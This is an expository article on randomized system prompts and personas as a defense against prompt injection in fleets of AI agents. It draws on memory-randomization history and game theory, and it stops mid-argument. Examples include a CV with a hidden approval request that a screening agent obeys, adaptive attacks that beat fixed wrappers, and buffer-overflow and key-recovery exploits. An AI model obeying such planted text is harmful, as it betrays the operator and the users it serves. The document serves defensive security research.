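# Randomized system prompts and personas as a moving-target defense for fleets of AI agents

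## What is shared when many agents run on one model?

A moving-target defense changes a computer system's configuration unpredictably, so that what an attacker has learned about the system is no longer useful. Operating systems do this when they load a program's parts at random memory addresses. Researchers have since proposed it for AI agents, programs in which a large language model pursues a task by calling tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. These defenses mostly vary text: the agent's standing instructions, the character it plays, or the markers around the documents it processes.

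The reason to randomize system prompts and personas is that many agents depend on a few families of models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025, nearly all of which rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. A trained model is a fixed set of numbers, its weights, and every agent built on it uses the same ones. The shared model is called the agents' base model, and the agents together are a fleet, whether one company operates them or hundreds do. An attack text that exploits a weakness in the weights may therefore work on agents run by unrelated operators.

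### How an agent's input is put together

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a loop. The agent receives its instructions, may look up background documents, may reason about a plan, and then produces a tool call. Software outside the model executes the call and adds the result to the text the model has already received, so untrusted results accumulate alongside trusted instructions. Then the loop begins again.

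Suppose a company uses an agent to screen job applications. The company writes a system prompt, the operator's instructions that come before everything else, telling the agent to score each CV against the company's requirements. The company's software then adds a row of symbols as a separator, the CV, a second separator, and a reminder that the text between the separators is material to score. The separators, the reminder and the template that arranges them make up the wrapper. The CV is outside text because the company does not control its author. The model receives the system prompt, wrapper and CV as one continuous string.

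In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes an attack on a CV screener of this kind. A candidate hides a request for approval in the CV, and the model acts on it as though the company had written it. Databases once had a similar flaw, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the user's text as an instruction. No equivalent exists inside a language model, which only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way the database flaw was.

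Chat models do have reserved vocabulary entries that mark where a user's turn or the model's reply starts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes them as structural delimiters that the model learns to parse. Developers also teach models which instructions take precedence. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* sets out a "chain of command" that assigns each instruction an authority level and tells the model how to resolve conflicts between sources. But the model only tends to follow this learned order, and nothing outside it stops the model from following lower-ranking text instead.

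Role markers can have little effect on how a model internally represents text, as an experiment in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) shows. The researchers trained small classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activations, which role marker surrounded a piece of text. Each training text appeared under every marker, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the marker. The researchers then ran a short conversation about gardening through the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. With the correct markers, the classifier assigned the model's reasoning passages to the reasoning role with an average probability of 85%. The figure was 83% without any markers and 85% when the whole conversation was wrapped in user markers. The classification therefore depended far more on the style of the passages than on their markers. This was a single conversation,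 though the paper reports the same pattern for other roles and models. The finding matters for randomization because an attacker still controls the style of their text, however the operator varies the markers.

### Jailbreaks, injections and how researchers count them

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what it was trained or instructed to refuse. A prompt injection puts instructions in text that an agent processes, and the agent follows them as if they came from its operator. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by whose intent the attack defeats. In a jailbreak the user works against the model's designer, while in an injection a bad actor works against the user. An injection is direct if the attacker types it into the agent's own input, and indirect if the attacker plants it in a web page, email or file that the agent will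 later fetch, as with the doctored CV.

Jailbreaks and injections overlap. In a survey of jailbreaks against agents, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) separate an attack's route from its goal. They count an injection as a jailbreak only if it gets past an explicit safety policy, so one that only redirects an authorized task doesn't qualify. The route probably matters more than the goal for a moving-target defense. Unpredictability should hinder an attacker who plants text on a web page more than one who chats with an agent, because the first may never see the targeted agents' prompts or answers, while the second can watch the replies and try again.

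Researchers report results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their goal according to a stated judge. The choice of judge and the definition of an attempt can both change the rate substantially. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants attacked 13 models across 41 scenarios. A success usually required both the harmful action and a final reply that concealed it from the user. The participants made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging, and succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts and 12.8% of submissions. The organizers calculate rates per attempt, which range from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

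The choice of judge has a smaller but still visible effect in *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that plants injections in the files, terminal output and other material that agents meet during long computing tasks. Across 19 models, the average attack success rate was 19.6% when a language model judged the logs and 15.4% when automatic checks looked for concrete traces of the attack. A drop of four points between two papers may therefore reflect only a different judge, so comparisons are safest within one experiment.

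Transfer means that an attack developed against one model or configuration succeeds against another. A universal attack is a single text that works against most or all of them. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked on 21 of the 41 target behaviors and on several model families. They also published 95 successful attacks on Alibaba's Qwen model that did not transfer to any closed-source model. The organizers note that participants could adapt a trick from one model to the next, which may inflate the apparent transfer. These results concern transfer between different models. Two agents on one base model with different system prompts are much more alike, so attacks probably transfer between them more easily.

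### Fixed attack lists and attackers who adapt

The simplest way to test a defense is to run a static attack set against it, which is a fixed list of attack texts written without knowledge of the defense. An adaptive attacker knows how the defense works and adjusts the attack to it, typically by generating candidates, scoring them against the defended system, altering the best ones and repeating. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defenses with adaptive attacks, using gradient methods, reinforcement learning, automated search and a competition with over 500 human participants. The original papers for most of these defenses reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

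Two of the 12 defenses change the wrapper, so they are closely related to randomized system prompts and personas. Spotlighting marks off part of the prompt with special delimiters, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. Nasr and colleagues measured attack success rates as low as 1% with a benchmark's static attacks, but their automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defenses.

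Both of those wrappers stay the same from one request to the next, so an attacker's search can optimize against them. A randomized wrapper removes that fixed target, at least in principle. A fair test has to follow the standard security convention, which goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, and assume that the attacker knows how the system works and lacks only the key. For a randomized prompt, the attacker would know the configuration pool (the set of prompts, personas or separators from which the defender draws) and how often the defender draws, but not the current draw. Replaying old attack texts against a freshly shuffled prompt is a much weaker test.

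In the survey by Wang, Li and colleagues, 14 of the 37 attack papers use automated optimization, yet defenses and benchmarks still rely mainly on hand-written attacks. None of the eight defenses tested in the survey combined high trustworthiness, high utility and low latency. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan, the company behind the public injection competition, has held further rounds, the latest in August 2026, and has opened a three-week bug bounty against production agents.

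### What the fleet has in common

Besides the weights, which are the most obvious shared part, agents can share prompts and tools. Customers of HubSpot's Breeze, a product for building business agents, fill in fields in base prompt templates, according to a case study by Staufer and colleagues, who observe the same approach across enterprise agent builders. Two customers of such a product may have agents with the same weights and much of the same prompt. Tools also overlap, as 20 of the 30 agents in the index support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside services.

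*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), written by two Federal Reserve economists in a personal capacity, treats a shared model, prompt template or tool as a common factor in the sense of portfolio theory. If agents fail independently, the fleet's average performance varies less as the fleet grows. A jailbreak or universal injection that strikes every agent at once is a common shock, and adding more agents of the same kind does not dilute it. The parameters are illustrative, so the paper offers a structural argument, not an estimate of how often such shocks occur.

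*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) distinguishes shared inputs from shared responses. Many agents may read the same poisoned item, and many may respond to it in the same way because they run on the same model. Varying the prompts does not stop the same web page from reaching every agent in the fleet. At most, it can make some of them ignore the instructions on the page.

### What an operator can vary

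Most operators rent access to a base model and cannot retrain it or change its role markers, which the provider sets. They control only the text they send and a few settings, as the CV screener can illustrate.

| What varies | In the CV screener |
|---|---|
| Wording of the system prompt | "Score each CV against our requirements" or "Rate how well this applicant fits the post" |
| Persona | a patient recruiter, a terse auditor |
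| Separators | a row of equals signs, a random string of letters |
| Order of the parts | instructions before the CV, after it, or both |
| Sampling settings | more or less randomness in the choice of each next word |
| Redraw schedule | a new draw for each CV, for each session, or once per agent |

Unlike the rest, sampling settings act on the output and leave the input unchanged. The usual ones are temperature, which makes unlikely words more or less probable, and top-p and top-k, which limit the choice to the most likely candidates. These settings are not always available. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, lists all three as unsupported from Claude Opus 4.7 onward.

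How long a leaked secret stays useful depends on how often it is redrawn. *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (Dorzhiev and Liu, 2026) points out that if a defender picks separators from a fixed pool, an attacker who learns one can exploit it in later requests. Generating a new separator for every request limits the leak to that request. At the other extreme, an agent that keeps one persona for as long as it runs differs from its neighbors but is a fixed target for anyone who studies it.

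Prompt wording can matter a great deal even without randomization. On a subset of cases with high attack success, Nguyen and colleagues cut the average success rate from 58.2% to 14.3% just by adding protective instructions to the prompt, though task completion fell unevenly. They tested against the benchmark's prepared attacks, so the warning about static sets applies. The effect of wording can also mislead anyone evaluating randomization. If a pool of new prompts lowers the success rate, the new prompts may be better than the old one, in which case the operator could get the same benefit by using only the best of them.

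All of these options change the surface form of what the model receives or how it samples words. Some operators can also change the model itself, since nine of the 30 agents in the index let users choose between providers. Using different models reduces shared failures but does not eliminate them. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between the forecasting errors of agents on the same model, and 0.40 between agents on different ones. With an average correlation ρ, N agents are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, so ten agents on one model count for about 1.4 and ten on different models for about 2.2. These figures come from ordinary forecasting errors, and shared vulnerability to attack could be higher or lower. Still, if agents on different models have this much in common, there is reason to doubt that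 changing only the persona would make agents on one model much more independent.

Randomized prompts rest on the hypothesis that an attacker who cannot predict the configuration cannot reuse an attack. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues, 2025) bases its randomly chosen separators on a version of this hypothesis, that an injection has to guess and break the structure of the prompt. Some injections do this by imitating the separator that closes the outside text. But the sentence in the candidate's CV contains no separator and requires no knowledge of the template. If the model obeys it because it sounds like an instruction, using different separators around the CV may have no effect.

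## How well did randomization work in conventional software?

Researchers proposed randomizing software about thirty years before anyone tried it on prompts, and attackers have had most of that time to adapt. In *Operating System Protection Through Program Evolution*, Fred Cohen (1993) argued that many attacks succeed because defenses stay the same while attacks change. He proposed automatically generating versions of a program that do the same work with different code, so that an attacker who had studied one version would have to start again on the next.

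*Building Diverse Computer Systems* (Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley, 1997) compared computers to biological populations, which are more vulnerable to disease when they have little genetic variety. Manufacturers try to make every copy of a program identical because that makes it easier to debug, distribute and maintain. But an attack script that works on one machine then probably works on thousands. If intruders had to tailor each attack to one machine, only valuable targets would be worth the effort, and their owners could pay for stronger protection. In 2003 a report by Dan Geer and others on the dominance of Microsoft's products brought this argument about "monoculture" to a wider public.

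Forrest and colleagues also proposed getting this variety from details that a programming language leaves open, such as where in memory a variable goes. Compilers usually settle these details the same way every time, and the researchers wanted them settled at random. Their first guideline was that a program must still give the same output for the same input on every machine. They also wanted the variation to go where it would disrupt known or expected attacks, to add little overhead, and to come from a random process, so that nobody had to write different versions by hand.

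### How a random address turns a takeover into a crash

The main target of these defenses was the buffer overflow, which goes as follows.

1. A program sets aside a fixed stretch of memory, a buffer, for incoming text. Suppose it holds 64 bytes.
2. Near the buffer lies the return address, a number that tells the processor where to continue when the current function ends.
3. The program copies the incoming text without checking its length. The attacker sends more than 64 bytes, and the excess overwrites the return address.
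4. The attacker has chosen the excess so that the new return address points to useful code. This may be code in the attacker's own message, or a function already in memory that runs any command it receives.
5. The function ends, the processor jumps to the new address, and the attacker controls the program.

To carry out the fourth step, the attacker must know an exact number in advance. When every copy of the program has the same layout, they can read the number off their own copy. If the operating system picks a random location each time the program starts, the old number points somewhere else, usually to memory that the program isn't allowed to use or that contains no sensible instructions, so the program crashes. A crash interrupts the service, but the attacker can't read or change any data, so Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight (2011), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, count it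 as a success for the defense.

Forrest and colleagues tested a simple version that disrupts the third step. They modified a compiler to add a random amount of padding, from 8 to 64 bytes in multiples of eight, to each large block of temporary memory. This changed the distance from the buffer to the return address. A known attack on lpr, the Linux printing program, failed against the recompiled version, and two other programs ran about as fast as before. The test used only one fixed attack, which language model researchers would call a static attack set with one member. The padding for each block had only eight possible sizes, so an attacker who knew about it might have succeeded by trial and error.

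The PaX project, which wrote security patches for Linux, published the first design for address-space layout randomization (ASLR) in July 2001. Its patch shifts three areas of memory by separate random amounts: the program's own code, its shared libraries, and the stack, which holds temporary data. PaX aimed to make a class of exploits fail with a calculable probability and to make failed attempts detectable through the crashes they cause. OpenBSD turned on a form of ASLR by default in 2003, followed by Linux in 2005 and then Windows Vista and Mac OS X. In 2011, Evans and colleagues called ASLR the most successful and widely deployed technique of its kind.

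### Entropy and the value of redrawing

The strength of such a defense depends on how uncertain the attacker is about the secret, which entropy measures in bits. If the secret's possible values have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. For 2^N equally likely values, this is N bits. If some values are more likely than others, the entropy is lower, and the attacker will try the likely ones first.

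On 32-bit Intel machines, PaX randomized the stack by 24 bits and the other two areas by 16 bits each. Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, showed how little protection 16 bits gave. They attacked the Apache web server, to which they had added a buffer overflow modeled on a real one in an Oracle module. The attack needed only the location of the standard C library, which had 65,536 possibilities, so the stack's 24 bits made no difference.

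Each probe overwrote the return address with a guess at the location of a function that pauses the program. A wrong guess crashed the process handling the connection, while a right one made the connection hang for 16 seconds. Since the library moves as a single block, the researchers could use that one address to locate everything else in it, including the function that runs commands. Over ten trials, the attack took an average of 216 seconds, ranging from 29 to 810.

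Apache's crash recovery made the attack easier. A parent process creates child processes to handle connections and replaces any that crash. Each new child inherits the parent's memory layout, so every wrong guess permanently ruled out one location. An obvious remedy is to randomize the layout again after each crash, and Shacham and colleagues calculated how much this would help.

With a fixed layout the attacker works through the 2^N possibilities in order. The right one is equally likely to come first, last or anywhere between, so the expected number of guesses is

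(1 + 2 + … + 2^N) / 2^N = (2^N + 1) / 2,

or about 32,768 for 16 bits. With a new layout after every guess, earlier failures are uninformative. Each guess succeeds with probability 1/2^N, and the expected number is 2^N, or 65,536. Even the fastest possible redraw schedule only doubles the attacker's work, which is the same gain as one more bit of entropy.

PaX's design document puts the chance of success within x guesses at x/2^N for a fixed layout and 1 − (1 − 2^−N)^x for a redrawn one. For 16 bits, the formulas give these results:

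| Guesses | Fixed layout | New layout after each guess |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 25% | 22% |
| 32,768 | 50% | 39% |
| 65,536 | 100% | 63% |

A larger secret helps far more. Shacham and colleagues expected 64-bit machines to offer at least 40 bits of randomness. At the speed of their Apache attack, finding a fixed 40-bit secret would take about 115 years on average. But extra randomness helps only if the attacker has to guess it. Shuffling the order of functions inside a library, for instance, adds a great deal of randomness, yet an attacker who needs just one function has no more locations to try than before.

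PaX recommended combining ASLR with a mechanism that detects and reacts to crashes. Shacham and colleagues doubted that this would work, because no administrator could diagnose the problem in the 216 seconds the attack took, and a server that shuts itself down after a crash lets anyone take it offline. If the alarm goes off at ten crashes a minute, the attacker can make nine guesses a minute without triggering it. At that rate, searching 16 bits takes two and a half days on average, so the alarm delays the attack but doesn't prevent it. The same alarm would be much more useful with a 40-bit secret, because guessing it would cause far too many crashes to go unnoticed.

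### How attackers avoided the search

Most later attacks did not search the whole space. Evans and colleagues sort attacks on randomized software into five classes and work out how much picking a new secret helps against each.

| Class of attack | How it defeats the randomization | Benefit of redrawing |
|---|---|---|
| Circumvention | It relies on nothing that the defense varies | None |
| Deputy | It gets the program to apply the secret transformation to the attacker's data | None |
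| Brute force and entropy reduction | It tries every value, or uses an attack that works for many values | At most doubles the expected time |
| Probing | It obtains the secret through a leak, then attacks | Some, if redraws are very frequent |
| Incremental | It recovers the secret piece by piece | Potentially large |

An attacker can circumvent basic ASLR simply by overwriting a value at a known distance from the buffer, because ASLR moves both together. Higher-level attacks can also circumvent randomization. Evans and colleagues note that randomizing a web server's memory and instructions does nothing against SQL injection, the database attack that David C compared with prompt injection. SQL injection exploits the application's logic, which works the same way wherever the code sits in memory.

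Entropy reduction lets one attack work against many values of the secret. An attacker can put harmless filler instructions before the malicious code, so that a jump to any point in the filler leads to that code. Evans and colleagues calculate that 127 bytes of filler remove up to seven bits of entropy. Attackers targeting web browsers used JavaScript to fill much of the memory with copies of the filler and code. A well-made attack of this kind often succeeds on the first attempt.

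Evans and colleagues define W as the set of secret values for which a given attack works. The attack's chance of success is the probability that the actual secret is in W. If W contains one of 65,536 equally likely values, the defense provides its full 16 bits, but if W contains half of them, it provides one bit, however many values there are. A universal attack is the limiting case, in which W contains every possible value.

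An attacker who can read addresses from the running program doesn't have to guess them, and PaX acknowledged that such an attack succeeds with 100% reliability. Many programs leak addresses by accident. For example, some C library functions can copy text without adding the marker that ends it. A program that then prints the text also prints whatever follows it in memory, which may include addresses.

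Randomization can fail even in a large address space. *Exploiting Linux and PaX ASLR's Weaknesses on 32- and 64-bit Systems* (Marco-Gisbert and Ripoll, 2016) lists an attack that bypasses full ASLR on 64-bit Linux in less than a second. Linux loaded a program's own code at a fixed distance from its libraries, so an attacker who found one address could calculate the others. Entropy can also shrink by accident. In May 2022 a change in Linux 5.18 aligned large files to bigger blocks of memory, which reduced the standard C library's entropy from 28 bits to 19 on 64-bit systems. Many 32-bit versions of Linux stopped randomizing the library's position altogether.

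Redrawing the layout does help against leaks, as Shacham and colleagues also point out, because a leaked layout is useless once the layout has changed. But the redraw has to happen before the attacker uses the leak. An automated attack needs only two network round trips, one for the leak and one for the exploit, and Evans and colleagues consider redrawing that fast too much overhead for most services.

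### Randomizing the instructions

Unlike ASLR, which hides where code is, instruction-set randomization hides the instruction encoding that the processor accepts. When the program starts, the system scrambles each byte of code with a byte of a random key, and it unscrambles the code just before execution. Code that an attacker injects was never scrambled, so the unscrambling turns it into nonsense and the program usually crashes. The method has no effect on attacks that reuse code already present, like the one on Apache.

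These keys were too long for brute force. One hardware design repeated a 32-bit key, which has about 4.3 billion possible values, and the software system RISE used a key as long as the program itself. Sovarel, Evans and Paul recovered such keys in small pieces in *Where's the FEEB?* (2005). Intel processors have a one-byte return instruction, so the attacker injects one byte, trying up to 256 values, until the server behaves as if it had executed a return. This reveals one byte of the key, and the attacker moves on to the next. A repeated 32-bit key takes at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 attempts. Where the return instruction produced no visible response, the researchers used a two-byte jump that puts the server into an endless loop.

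They also wrote a tiny program that loads a worm, a self-spreading attack, in small chunks, so an attacker needed only 100 bytes of the key to run a worm of any length. The jump attack recovered 100 bytes in just over six minutes on average, and the return attack in under two.

This test favored the attacker. Sovarel and colleagues built the vulnerable server themselves, turned off address randomization and modified RISE so that all the server's child processes shared one key. The original RISE generated new key bytes for each child and was not vulnerable to the attack. Changing the key stopped the attack because the attacker had to start again before collecting enough pieces of the key, though changing it hardly matters against brute force.

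How much re-randomization helps depends on how often the key changes. Evans and colleagues model an attacker who recovers a four-byte key one byte at a time, which takes at most 1,024 probes if the key never changes. Their model implies an average of about 110,000 probes if the key changes after every 100 probes, and about 17 billion if it changes after every four. At the speed of the Apache attack, the first would take about 12 minutes and the second more than three years. Evans and colleagues therefore judge changing the key every 50 or 100 probes ineffective. They also report that a system could change its instruction keys every 100 milliseconds while running about 14% slower on average, so frequent changes were practical at least in this case.

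Turning off address randomization made the attack easier for another reason. When an attack must defeat two random defenses at once, the numbers of possibilities multiply, so the bits add up. Evans and colleagues give the example of a 24-bit address and a one-byte piece of an instruction key, which together require a 32-bit guess. If the attacker can test each part separately, the total work is only the sum of the two smaller searches. An attack that reuses existing code still needs only the address.

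### Comparing variants

All of these defenses fail when the attacker learns the secret. *N-Variant Systems* (Cox, Evans and colleagues, 2006) describes a defense that has no secret. It runs two variants of a server and gives both the same input. Every valid memory address begins with the bit 0 in one variant and the bit 1 in the other, so an exploit that contains a complete address can be valid in at most one of them. If it takes over the first variant, it crashes the second, and a monitor stops both before any output leaves the machine. An attacker who knows exactly how both variants work may still be unable to write an input that compromises both.

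The guarantee depends on two conditions. The first, which Cox and colleagues call normal equivalence, is that the variants stay in matching states on ordinary input, so that any difference signals an attack. The second, detection, is that any input that compromises one variant visibly disrupts another. They argue that their design meets both conditions for attacks that supply a whole address. But an attacker who can overwrite only the last part of an existing address leaves the first bit intact and may succeed in both variants.

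Normal equivalence was hard to achieve even for ordinary programs. In the first prototype, the variants ran on separate machines, and a harmless difference such as the time printed on a web page could look like an attack. Cox and colleagues then moved both variants onto one machine and modified the Linux kernel to answer their requests identically. This version slowed responses by about 18% on a lightly used Apache server and cut throughput by 48% on a fully loaded one, because the computer did most of the work twice.

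### Which of these properties a prompt has

Evans and colleagues distinguish between low-level diversity, which changes only details that the programming language leaves undefined, and diversity in an application's higher-level behavior. The second kind usually requires people to write the variants by hand, and its security is much harder to reason about. Randomized system prompts and personas are closer to the second kind. Memory randomization worked, where it did, because the exploit depended on the exact value of a secret, the secret had many possible values, wrong guesses were visible, and the program's function did not change.

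Most attacks on prompts don't depend on the prompt's exact wording. Evans and colleagues would call the request hidden in the candidate's CV a circumvention attack, and redrawing the prompt gives no added protection against it. Random separators create an exact dependence only for injections that imitate the closing separator, since those have to match it.

A prompt can easily contain a large secret. Sixteen random lowercase letters have about 75 bits of entropy, far more than PaX had on 32-bit machines. Personas are harder to produce in large numbers, because someone has to write them or at least check that they work. A pool of 64 equally likely personas has six bits, and an attack text that works on half of them leaves the defender with one bit.

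Failed attacks on an agent are also less visible. An agent that ignores the instruction in a CV returns a score, and nothing crashes. The operator learns of the attack only by looking for it, with a separate detector or perhaps by comparing differently prompted copies.

That comparison depends on the last property, unchanged function. A correct program computes the same result at any address, but a language model's answer depends on its prompt. A "patient recruiter" and a "terse auditor" may score an honest CV differently, and even one prompt can produce two different answers when sampling is random. Prompt variants therefore lack the strict normal equivalence that Cox and colleagues required, so a difference between two agents is weak evidence of an attack.

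One advantage of prompts over memory layouts is that they are easy to re-randomize. The PaX developers considered it infeasible to move a running program in memory, because the information needed to do so is lost once the program has loaded. An operator can send a new prompt with every request, which should help against probing and incremental attacks but won't stop a malicious sentence that works under all of the prompts.

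## Under what conditions does a random choice of prompt lower an attacker's success?

An exploit either works or fails at a given memory address, but an attack on a prompt usually works some of the time, so working out its chances takes a table of probabilities. Write V(a,c) for the chance that attack a succeeds against configuration c, and p(c) for the probability that the defender draws c. An attacker who knows the pool and the probabilities, but not the current draw, has a best single try worth

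max over a of Σ p(c) V(a,c), summing over the configurations c.

Suppose the company with the CV screener has three system prompts, each with a different persona: a recruiter, an auditor and a clerk. An attacker has a separate attack text tuned to each prompt. The figures are invented.

| Attack tuned to | Recruiter prompt | Auditor prompt | Clerk prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
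| Auditor | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Clerk | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If the company always uses the recruiter prompt and the attacker knows it, the first attack succeeds with probability 0.9. If the company draws each prompt a third of the time, each attack succeeds with probability (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3, or about 0.37.

### The best mix and the best attack

The company wants the probabilities that make the attacker's best try as poor as possible. This gives the minimax value of the table:

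v = min over p of max over a of Σ p(c) V(a,c).

The attacker can also choose among attacks at random, so as to do well whichever prompt comes up. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that, when the table is finite, the highest success rate the attacker can guarantee this way equals the lowest limit the company can guarantee by randomizing its prompts. In the example, an attacker who picks one of the three texts at random succeeds with probability 0.37 against every prompt. The company therefore cannot get below 0.37 with any other choice of probabilities, so the uniform draw is optimal.

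Von Neumann's theorem doesn't cover real attackers, who choose from a practically unlimited set of texts. Image classifiers also face an infinite set of possible attacks, and for them Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) proved in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* that the two answers still agree if both sides can randomize.

A fixed prompt is a mix that puts all the probability on one prompt, so the best mix is never worse than the best fixed prompt. It is strictly better when all the attacks that succeed most often against the best fixed prompt succeed less often against some other prompt or mix of prompts. Shifting a little probability to that alternative then lowers the attacker's highest achievable success rate. If no such alternative exists, the company should use its best prompt every time.

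If the attacker also has a universal attack that succeeds with probability 0.6 on all three prompts, v rises from 0.37 to 0.6. Randomizing is still better than using a known fixed prompt, against which the attacker succeeds with probability 0.9, but the third prompt no longer helps. An even draw from two prompts already holds the tuned attacks to 0.5, below the universal attack's 0.6, so adding more prompts of the same kind doesn't lower v. The company would need a prompt that resists the universal attack. If that attack succeeded with probability 0.9 on every prompt, randomizing would not help.

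### More than one try

Attackers seldom stop after one failure. Suppose this attacker gets three tries, needs only one success, and the tries are independent once the prompt has been chosen. If the company picks one prompt at random and keeps it secret for all three tries, the attacker can send each of the three tuned texts once, and one will match. The chance of at least one success is then 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.92. If the company draws a new prompt before each try, the chance is 1 − (1 − 0.367)³, or about 0.75.

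Redrawing the prompt slows an attacker's search but doesn't stop it, as with randomized memory layouts. The attacker's chance of success reaches 0.90 by the fifth try and 0.99 by the tenth.

Redrawing can even help an attacker who sends the same text each time:

| Three tries | Secret prompt, kept throughout | New draw for each try |
|---|---|---|
| Three tuned attacks in turn | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| One tuned attack, repeated | 0.51 | 0.75 |

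Changing the prompt between attempts gives an attacker who repeats the same text a new chance each time of meeting a prompt it works against, while a text that doesn't match a fixed prompt has the same low odds on every attempt. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the Nag Factor, a term from research on children who repeat a request until their parents give in. A randomized classifier that labels an image correctly with probability p gets N repeats all correct with probability pᴺ, which shrinks as N grows, whereas a classifier with its randomness frozen gives the same answer every time.

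One test used randomized smoothing, a defense that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Against an attacker who only resubmitted the same image, fresh noise made the defense less robust than fixed noise, even with the 100 copies that the original defense used.

The attacker's method determines which row of the table applies. An attacker who chats with the agent can vary the text, so redrawing the prompt lowers their chance of success. An attacker who plants one text on a web page and waits for many visits repeats the same attack, so redrawing raises their chance of success if they need to succeed only once.

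### Measured tables and differential immunity

Researchers filled in tables like these for image classifiers well before anyone did so for prompts. Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2017), in *MTDeep*, proposed a moving-target defense that keeps several neural networks and picks one at random for each image. Their attacker knows all the networks and computes a small distortion for each, chosen to make that network mislabel images. The researchers then tried every distortion on every network. For three networks that read handwritten digits, the distortions caused errors at these rates:

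| Network | Attack on convolutional | Attack on multilayer | Attack on recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 88% | 52% | 25% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 64% | 98% | 62% |
| Recurrent | 64% | 76% | 90% |

The best single network is the convolutional one, which an informed attacker fools 88% of the time. Choosing among the three networks with equal probability lowers this to 76%. The best mix, which uses them 27%, 6% and 67% of the time, lowers it to about 70%. It uses the recurrent network most often, even though that network is slightly weaker than the convolutional one on its own, because the best proportions depend on how the networks' weaknesses overlap. The gain was larger for six networks that classify photographs, where accuracy under attack was about 22% for the best single network and 42% for the best mix.

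In Sengupta and colleagues' model, the defender also serves honest users, so it maximizes a weighted sum of accuracy on attacked and ordinary images, with weights based on how common attacks are. If attacks are rare enough, the defender does best by always using the network that is most accurate on ordinary images.

They named the property that makes switching worthwhile differential immunity. An ensemble has it to the extent that each attack works on one configuration and fails on the others. With success rates e(c,a) in percent, they define it as

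δ = min over a of [max e(c,a) − min e(c,a) + 1] / [max e(c,a) + 1],

where the inner maximum and minimum run over configurations. The added ones prevent division by zero. A δ near 1 means that every attack has some configuration on which it nearly always fails, and a δ near 0 means that at least one attack works about equally well everywhere.

The three digit-reading networks score 0.29. The CV screener's three prompts score (90 − 10 + 1) / (90 + 1), or 0.89. The universal attack lowers their score to 1/61, or 0.016.

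δ can overstate or understate the benefit of randomizing. It uses only the highest and lowest success rates for each attack, so an attack that succeeds 90% of the time on nine prompts and 10% of the time on a tenth contributes 0.89, even though a uniform draw over the ten would let it through 82% of the time. Conversely, adding a weak attack that succeeds 5% of the time on every prompt lowers δ to 0.17 but leaves the attacker's best success rate at 0.37. The minimax value, which can be computed from the same table, has neither problem.

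### Weak prompts in the pool

Suppose the company improves its recruiter prompt until the attack tuned to it succeeds only 20% of the time, and leaves the other two prompts alone. If the company picks among the three prompts uniformly at random, the attacker still succeeds 37% of the time by targeting the auditor or the clerk instead. That is nearly double the 20% the attacker would get if the company always used the recruiter prompt.

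The best mix for this table draws the recruiter prompt 80% of the time and each of the others 10%, which lowers the value from 0.2 to 0.18. The weak prompts therefore help slightly, but the company would need accurate success rates to find those weights. With rough estimates, it could easily choose a mix that raises the value above 0.2.

Sengupta and colleagues ran into this problem after they trained their digit networks to resist the original distortions and also gave the attacker a stronger method. The convolutional network was wrong at most 20% of the time, the multilayer network 37%, and the recurrent network 40%. Choosing a network uniformly at random gave an error rate of 23%, slightly worse than using the convolutional network alone. The rates for the stronger method come from only 20 images, so the three-point difference is only illustrative.

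A better mix, based on their table, would use the convolutional network about 60% of the time, the multilayer one 40% and the recurrent one never, which would lower the error rate to 16%. The multilayer network is worth including despite its poor worst case because it resists the attack to which the convolutional network is most vulnerable. The recurrent network is even more vulnerable to that attack. An operator who ranked prompts by their individual scores would overlook a prompt that is weak alone but useful in a mix.

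### The dispute over randomized classifiers

These examples take the members of the pool as given. A more ambitious claim is that a random choice can be more robust than any single classifier, however well designed. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) argued for this in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, using a game in which the defender picks a classifier and the attacker shifts each input slightly, incurring a small penalty for making changes. If neither side randomizes, the game has no equilibrium, because the attacker's best attack on any classifier is one that another classifier would handle better.

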